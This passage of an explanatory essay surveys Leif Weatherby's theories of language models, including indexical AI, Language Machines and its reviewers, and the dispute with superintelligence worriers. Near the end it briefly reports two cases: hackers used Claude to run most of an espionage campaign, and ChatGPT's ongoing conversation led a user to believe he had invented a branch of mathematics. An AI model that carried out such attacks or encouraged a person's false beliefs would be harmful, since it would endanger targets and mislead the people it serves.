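They take their terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three ways in which a sign can stand for an object. An icon resembles its object, as a drawing of a dog does. An index has a real connection with its object, as a paw print has with the dog or a weathervane with the wind. A symbol depends on convention, like the word "dog". Most signs combine all three. Peirce thought icons were especially good for discovery, because people can learn things from an icon that its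 maker did not put there. For instance, two photographs of the same place can be enough to draw a map.

Early AI researchers gave computers symbols with fixed meanings and rules for combining them. The computers had no link of their own to the outside world. Connectionists suspected that intelligence lay in the links beneath and between such symbols. Weatherby and Justie identify these links as indexes, and so call the AI built on them indexical.

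Weatherby and Justie's main example is a network that learns to recognise a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog that is easy to confuse with a white wolf. The network starts with random weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learns from labelled pictures. When it gets one wrong, an algorithm works backwards through the layers to estimate how much each weight contributed to the error. After many pictures, certain combinations of features lead reliably to the label "Samoyed". Weatherby and Justie argue that the network never acquires an idea of what a Samoyed is, only a set of pathways that point to the label.

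They use a small problem from logic to show why the middle, or "hidden", layers matter. The function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold. To avoid firing when both inputs are 0, it needs a threshold of at least 0. To fire for either input alone, it needs each weight to be above the threshold. But then the sum of the weights is also above the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Adding a hidden unit that fires only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total, fixes this. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

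A person can see the XOR rule by looking at the whole table of inputs and outputs, while the network has only its weights. This makes no difference for XOR, since anyone can check the answers by logic, but it matters a great deal when a network is used to judge who should get a loan or how long someone should spend in jail, because no table of correct answers exists for those questions. Weatherby and Justie think people trust the results anyway because the output resembles the work of an intelligent mind, a mistake they call the "naïve iconic interpretation" of AI. This is the most persuasive part of the article, and a reader could accept it while rejecting Peirce's categories.

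The article's example for images is LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun's team developed with 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Each picture is 28 pixels square. The first layer slides four filters, each five pixels square, across the picture and records where each finds its feature, such as an edge or a curve, which produces four maps of 24 by 24. The next layer averages neighbouring values and reduces the maps to 12 by 12, so that a slightly shifted stroke still counts as the same stroke. Another round of filtering and averaging produces twelve maps of 4 by 4, or 192 values, which the last layer turns into a score for each of the ten digits. In the article's terms, the filters make indexes out of the picture, and the averaging groups them into something that a person might later take for an icon.

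With language, they argue, the process is reversed, and networks build icons out of symbols and indexes. They borrow from Roman Jakobson, who described two kinds of aphasia. Patients with one kind could replace a word with a related one but could not put a sentence together. Patients with the other could continue a sentence but could not find substitutes for its words. Lists of numbers that place similar words near each other resemble the first condition, because they capture likeness of meaning without grammar. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, handles both word substitution and sentence construction.

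It does this through a step called attention. For each token, the network computes a score for how relevant the other tokens are, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Weatherby and Justie compare this to pointing, and note that a pronoun like "they" is already an index, which a model has to connect to the right noun. Their account simplifies the mathematics by describing softmax as sorting values into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1. In practice the weights are often spread over many tokens, so a model usually points to several tokens at once.

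GPT-2's report on four-horned unicorns illustrates what Weatherby and Justie mean by a linguistic icon. Readers recognise it at once as science news, although no single word in it has that quality. The extra horns then undermine that impression, because a word like "unicorn" also indicates the kind of imaginary world it belongs to. Weatherby and Justie conclude that the "old suspicion" that computers handle only syntax, not meaning, "should finally be laid to rest". They wrote this before ChatGPT, so Weatherby's view that language models handle meaning was not a reaction to it.

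### Objections to the argument

An index in Peirce's ordinary sense needs a real object. A network that generates a convincing photograph of a face has no such object, because the person does not exist. Weatherby and Justie rely here on a special case in Peirce, an "index of a peculiar kind", in which particular uses of symbols affect one another. This covers the generated face, but it makes the index much less like a weathervane, because pieces of data now point to one another and their connection to the world depends on where they came from.

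The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks instead that networks form general categories roughly as John Locke said people do, by abstracting what examples have in common. This would make networks closer to users of icons. Weatherby and Justie reply that a network never compares whole things, but one of their own cases gives Buckner some support. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a network to detect whether a row of inputs was symmetrical. Training gave its hidden units equal and opposite weights for mirrored positions, so a symmetrical row cancelled out. The network therefore compares the two halves, even if no part of it takes in the whole row.

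They also concede in a note that a trained network is strictly an icon, because it is a very long equation and Peirce counted equations as icons. They call it a "God's-eye" icon because no person could take it in. That is less true than it was in 2022, since researchers have learned to identify some of the features inside networks and what those features respond to. The warning about trust still applies wherever nobody has done this work.

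The article ends with two proposals about capitalism. The first is that companies profit from data by bringing labour under the control of systems such as ride-hailing apps, which match drivers with passengers, direct them through the city, and collect data whether or not they follow the route. The second is that capital now takes the form of a partly automated loop between what people do and what these systems decide. Weatherby and Justie offer both as "theses for future work", and the article gives examples but no economic evidence for them. Justie discussed labour further in the rest of the dissertation, which includes a study of postal workers who read addresses that machines cannot.

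### "Digital Dialectics"

Weatherby's next joint project, *Digital Theory* (Fazi, Galloway and colleagues, 2025), dealt with computing at a more basic level. It defines the digital as any mediation that uses discrete units, which makes it far older than the computer. Three of the four authors, M. Beatrice Fazi, Handelman and Weatherby, belong to the lab, while Alexander Galloway is not listed as a member. The four reject the idea that continuous, "analog" experience is more real than anything digital. They also criticise opponents of AI hype who keep appealing to the body, arguing that these critics do not take the formal side of computing seriously enough to counter its dangers under capitalism.

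In their chapter "Digital Dialectics", Handelman and Weatherby argue that the digital rests on a contradiction within number. In a computer, the same string of ones and zeros can be a quantity or an instruction. The historian George Dyson wrote that Turing and John von Neumann erased the distinction between numbers that mean things and numbers that do things. Handelman and Weatherby think this is only half right, because a computer works by coordinating the two roles. They say this was obscured by a mid-century quarrel between logical positivists, who treated the digital as pure syntax, and the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School, who thought dialectics applied to culture and society but not to numbers.

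An engineer could object that there is no contradiction here, because at any given moment the processor treats a string either as data or as an instruction, depending on the point it has reached in the program. Handelman and Weatherby use "dialectics" to mean the ability to hold two opposed ideas together, and a machine that needs both roles for the same string fits that description. A reader unfamiliar with Hegel is most likely to question whether the roles are opposed or only different.

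## Writing on language models since ChatGPT

Weatherby began writing about language models for general readers in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first essay, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* in Jacobin, opens with a statement that Vanderbilt University's office for equity, diversity and inclusion issued that February about a shooting at Michigan State University. The statement urged people to "come together as a community", and a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The office apologised a day later, after an outcry. Weatherby thought only the footnote was remarkable, because the rest was boilerplate.

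Weatherby dismissed the debate over whether language models are intelligent as "mostly vapor", but thought they could deskill office work and programming as the factory had deskilled manual work. According to the caption under the essay's photograph, they "bring ideology to the surface, and they do it quantitatively".

### Ideology in numbers

Ideology here means the stock phrases and associations that frame what people say without their noticing. Critics of ideology used to have to infer these associations by reading, but a language model expresses them as probabilities. Suppose that after "we come together as a", a model gives "community" a probability of 0.6 and "crowd" 0.001. "Community" is then 600 times as likely, and the ratio measures how conventional the phrase is.

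In *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a case from Weatherby's later book. A chatbot summarised *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, fairly accurately. When Weatherby asked about Matthew Handelman's book on mathematics and the same circle of thinkers, the chatbot kept bringing up the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that few people have written about both Adorno and mathematics. Those who have include scholars who do hold this view and far-right writers who accuse Adorno's circle of spreading relativism. If he is right, the mistake shows which ideas occur together in the training text, in what Weatherby calls a "semantic package".

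Without the training data, this explanation remains a guess. Companies also train chatbots to be polite and cautious, so a bland sentence about community may reflect OpenAI's preferences more than the culture's. The caption's claim that this "has never happened before" is too strong. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan had already measured prejudices in word associations that a program had learned from web text. They found, for instance, that European-American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American names were. In 2023 a model could also turn such associations into a finished statement for an office to send, which was new.

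Weatherby next criticized the linguist Noam Chomsky. In March 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics" by building a flawed idea of language into technology. Weatherby replied in *The Silicon-Tongued Devil* (Jacobin, 2024) that Chomsky had opposed this idea of language since the 1950s, so his alarm was unsurprising. Weatherby doubted that Chomsky's blend of cognitive science and politics could explain what ChatGPT does.

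### The argument of *Language Machines*

The University of Minnesota Press published the book that followed, *Language Machines* (Weatherby, 2025), in June 2025. It begins by criticizing what Weatherby calls remainder humanism, the mistake of defining the human as whatever machines cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. This definition sets people against machines, as in the folk song about John Henry racing a steam drill, and less counts as human with every new machine. Weatherby told Manley that this thinking "hit a dead end" with ChatGPT, because many critics had reserved language for people. Weatherby wants to study what machines produce without first settling whether people or machines do it better. Giving up remainder humanism does not mean that people and machines are the same.

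The alternative is the structuralist idea of value as position in a system. The table below illustrates this with invented counts of how often each word on the left appears near each word along the top in a small collection of texts.

| | drink | hot | pay | overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| tea | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| invoice | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Each row is a word's position. To compare two words, a program can multiply their rows entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the product of the rows' lengths (a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). "Coffee" and "tea" score 0.99 out of 1, while "coffee" and "invoice" score 0.16. The program needs no information about what coffee is. As in Saussure's example of *sheep* and *mutton*, the position of "coffee" depends on the other words in the language. If English lost the word "tea" and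 people called both drinks "coffee", the row for "coffee" would become 17, 11, 3 and 0, although the drink itself had not changed.

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale gives another argument for this view in Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same texts tend to end up with the same relative positions, even though their numbers differ.

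A full table for 50,000 words would have 2.5 billion cells. A program that gives each word 300 numbers needs only 15 million, so it has to keep the regularities and drop much of the rest. Weatherby calls a language model a compressed picture of the whole system in roughly this sense, though a modern model also adjusts each word's numbers to the surrounding text. He told Manley that the compressed model contains "a shocking majority of the entire written record". That is an overstatement, since much writing has never been online and much of the rest survives in the model only as patterns.

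The last step in Weatherby's argument is to separate language from cognition. Neither readers nor software can reliably tell a model's prose from a person's, and NYU switched off its plagiarism checker soon after ChatGPT appeared. Yet people learn to write from far less text than models do, and almost certainly by different means. Weatherby argues that if such different processes can both produce language, then language has a structure that does not depend on thought. Weatherby does not conclude that the models are intelligent, and doubts that "intelligence" is a coherent idea.

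Weatherby uses Claude Shannon's theory of information to explain how this structure can produce text. "Beware of the", for example, will probably continue with "dog" or "step". Shannon called the predictable part of a message redundancy, and a random string of letters has none. Weatherby finds meaning in the redundancy, because the likely continuations reflect the sorts of things people beware of. He calls the model's numbers a "poetic heat map", and a prompt activates part of it. "Poetic" is Roman Jakobson's term for language that draws attention to its own wording, as the campaign slogan "I like Ike" does in his example. Weatherby suggests that LLM should stand for "large literary machine", but adds that only a person can write a poem, since a poem requires an intention.

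### Marx and the value of a word

Marx begins *Capital* with goods that people exchange, such as twenty yards of linen for one coat. Linen's usefulness as cloth does not determine how many coats people can exchange it for, because its exchange value appears only in relation to other goods. Saussure made a similar point about a five-franc coin. People can exchange the coin for bread or compare it with a one-franc coin, just as they can exchange a word for an idea or compare it with other words. Weatherby therefore treats the sign's two sides, sound and concept, as a version of the tension between exchange and use in a commodity. In the interview with Manley, he said that the value of a word, which has "no positive content" of its own, works "exactly" as value and price do in Marx.

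The word "exactly" is hard to defend. Marx thought that labour lay behind the rates of exchange. If a new loom halves the labour that goes into linen, twenty yards will buy only half a coat. Nothing in Saussure corresponds to that labour. The comparison holds for the way value appears in a system, but Marx also had a theory of where value comes from. Weatherby also uses Marx for a simpler point that doesn't depend on the analogy, the "pretty ho-hum story" of employers using the models to make intellectual work more like factory work.

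### Bender's and Chomsky's side

Weatherby regards Emily Bender's appeal to the speaker's intent as a retreat. He also rejects the phrase "synthetic text", which critics use for the output of models, because he considers all text artificial.

Bender has a good answer in a thought experiment that she published with Alexander Koller in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can impersonate one of them. When the other writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Today's models would answer the question easily because people have written so much about bears, so the story has failed as a prediction, but its underlying argument survives. If readers supply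 the meaning, their inability to tell two texts apart is a fact about readers and doesn't show that the texts are equivalent.

Weatherby could reply that the forged signature still spells a name. A sentence means something in English whatever produced it, and Weatherby's theory explains this kind of meaning well. It explains much less about what a particular person means by saying the sentence, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

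Weatherby objects that Chomsky identifies language with a mental capacity and so claims, in effect, that words are not language. Chomsky can answer that children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs, so the model's success is little evidence of how people learn. Weatherby concedes the difference in data. Chomsky also argued that such models could learn languages impossible for humans just as well as human ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English with scrambled word orders and unnatural rules. The models learned these versions less easily than ordinary English, which is evidence against Chomsky's claim.

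A reader who commented on Farrell's review defended Chomsky differently, arguing that a transformer is itself the simplest kind of generative grammar in Chomsky's sense, and that Chomsky too had studied syntax apart from meaning. That is why his sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. On this view, Weatherby did not need to go back to Jakobson for a theory of language that ignores human concerns.

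### The reviews

Farrell called *Language Machines* "by some distance the most intellectually stimulating and original book" he had read on language models, though he said he recognised perhaps 40 per cent of its references. He disagrees with Weatherby mainly about the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who describes language models as a cultural technology, a means of passing on what people already know. Weatherby criticises her work, while Farrell relies on it and thinks her view and Weatherby's can coexist.

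*Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025) describes the book as "rich, dense, frankly difficult". Kirschenbaum summarised its central claim as a deep likeness between the transformer and a theory of signs, and pointed out two gaps. The book seems to treat Indo-European languages as language in general, and its examples come only from English and German. It also leaves out aphasia, which is odd because Weatherby and Justie had used Jakobson's work on aphasia in "Indexical AI". The first gap matters more to the theory, since a claim about language in general needs evidence from languages with very different structures.

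Sean Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer, reviewed *Language Machines* for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He wanted analysts to treat a model's errors as clues to the assumptions in its training text and to check all machine-written material for bias. He also thought they should never use such material for final estimates, because nobody can audit the reasoning. Barnes complained that Weatherby writes for academics, and objected that not everything a model produces is ideological kitsch. He concluded that the machines are fluent but lack understanding. That conclusion is a little at odds with the book, because it is close to the contest between people and machines that Weatherby wanted to leave behind.

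Wolfendale makes the most serious criticism, though he accepts that language models vindicate Saussure. He places inference at the core of meaning, and Weatherby hardly discusses it. A trained parrot can say "That's red!" at the right moment without grasping that red things are coloured and not green. "Strange" and "queer" often support the same inferences but carry different associations, and a language model learns both kinds of relation mixed together. This would explain why the models were better at style than at logic. Wolfendale suggests that newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps and train on answers that a program can check, may be learning to separate the two. If so, Weatherby has described an early stage in a development towards cognition, and the clean separation in the last step of the book's argument would not last.

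He also finds mistakes in the scholarship. For example, Weatherby reads the logician Gottlob Frege as equating meaning with reference, although Frege distinguished the two. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can understand one without the other.

### AI as bureaucracy

On 29 May 2025, a few weeks before the book came out, Weatherby published a political essay in The Ideas Letter, *Our Spreadsheet Overlords*, which describes AI as "an avant-garde form of digital bureaucracy". The example is a spreadsheet Weatherby keeps of students' names, email addresses and graduation dates. Excel can store and sort these entries but cannot interpret them, so a person has to turn them into a memo or a decision. Bureaucrats have moved between numbers and words in this way since governments began collecting data on a large scale in the nineteenth century. A language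 model does this on request, in both directions, and Weatherby calls it a "semantic spreadsheet".

Weatherby warns that whoever controls the records could then act on them with a one-sentence instruction. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project in the Trump administration, which worked with the data company Palantir on a single point of access to the tax agency's data. Weatherby imagines an official asking for a list of all Marxists and ordering that their payments be stopped and the immigration authorities notified. The essay has no evidence that anyone gave such an order. Farrell made a related argument in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, tracing part of the project to a mistaken picture of bureaucracy as centralised coordination. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) is more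 hopeful, and argues that AI could serve the public under accountable leaders, with open procedures and independent inspectors. Weatherby accepts that democratic uses are possible, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely they are.

The essay also describes a "performance fallacy", the habit of mistaking success on a test for intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and nobody now thinks it was intelligent. Weatherby asks what it could mean to call a model 87 per cent intelligent because it scores 87 per cent on a set of puzzles. This is a fair objection to the word "intelligence", but it does not help anyone decide how much a system can do, which is what an employer or a government will mainly care about.

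### Weatherby's writing in 2026

Early in 2026, Weatherby wrote in *The New York Times* about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In June he published a longer essay, *Reify This*, in The Ideas Letter with Tyler Shoemaker, who teaches English at Texas A&M, and Benjamin Recht, an engineer at Berkeley. *Reify This* criticizes interpretability, the research that tries to find out how models work inside, for reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. The essay compares this to the history of IQ. Early psychologists noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were correlated, used a statistical method to condense the correlations into a single factor, *g*, and then took *g* for a real thing that caused the scores. As Stephen Jay Gould pointed out, the method will find a factor in any set of data.

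The three authors think Anthropic repeated this mistake. Its researchers recorded the numbers inside their model Claude and trained a second network to find recurring patterns in them. One pattern appeared whenever Claude processed text or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude also labelled the patterns. Labels from later experiments by other researchers can be absurd. For example, a line about Homer's epic journey was labelled "numeric values and related words".

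Anthropic can answer this criticism with an experiment. Its researchers fixed the bridge pattern at a high value, and Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The early psychologists could not raise *g* in a pupil and see whether the marks rose. The result is good evidence that this pattern does something in the model, though it does not vindicate millions of other labels. The criticism also applies to Weatherby, whose "semantic packages" are names that a reader has given to patterns in a model's output.

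The rest of the essay extends the charge to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it describes as an attempt to write a fictional character into existence. It also extends the charge to ordinary users. Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for three weeks and came to believe he had invented a branch of mathematics called "chronoarithmics". The essay argues that this could happen to anyone, because a model keeps offering a next idea that feels like a discovery, whereas science tightly limits which idea may come next.

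### "An event that is not occurring"

Weatherby also counts people who warn about superintelligence as remainder humanists. In his view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others accept that machines will outdo people at everything and then ask what to do with the little that is left. Weatherby told Manley in 2025 that they are trying to survive "an event that is not occurring" and that their mathematics is "utterly incorrect", but he did not say where the error is. The description fits Yudkowsky badly, since he wants governments to stop the development of such machines, rather than to protect what little they would leave to people.

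In Farrell's summary of the book, Weatherby is confident because a language can have biases but not goals, and the same holds for a mathematical model of a language. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered this kind of argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They understand intelligence as skill at predicting and steering events, and a chess program can steer a game to victory without any inner life. English has no goals, but a company can connect a model of English to tools and train it to finish tasks.

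Events since the interview have favoured Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had chosen the targets for an espionage campaign and used Claude to carry out most of it, over many steps and with little human help. None of this amounts to superintelligence, and models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. But AI companies now use their models for much of their own coding, including work on the next models, and many of these writers expected AI that improves AI to lead to superintelligence. Weatherby was right in 2025 that superintelligence had not arrived, but his remark is a weaker reason to ignore the risk now than it was then.

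A reply to *Reify This* also comes from mathematics. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof, supplies the tight constraint that Brooks's conversations lacked, and it can check proofs written by a language model or a person.

Saussure's theory that words get their value from their positions could be true whether or not a system built on words is dangerous or earns a gold-medal score in mathematics. Weatherby mistakenly treated an account of how models handle language as a limit on what engineers could build with those models.

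### Work in progress

The essay with Handelman has since appeared as "Digital Dialectics". The book on cybernetics and German Idealism is still unpublished and has no public title or date.

In March 2026 Weatherby and Shoemaker also organised a workshop on cultural AI at NYU, where the statistician Cosma Shalizi spoke about generative AI as a way of retrieving and combining what people have already written. Weatherby suggested that Shalizi was trying to revive structuralism, and Shalizi wrote in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2026) that he was still thinking this over.
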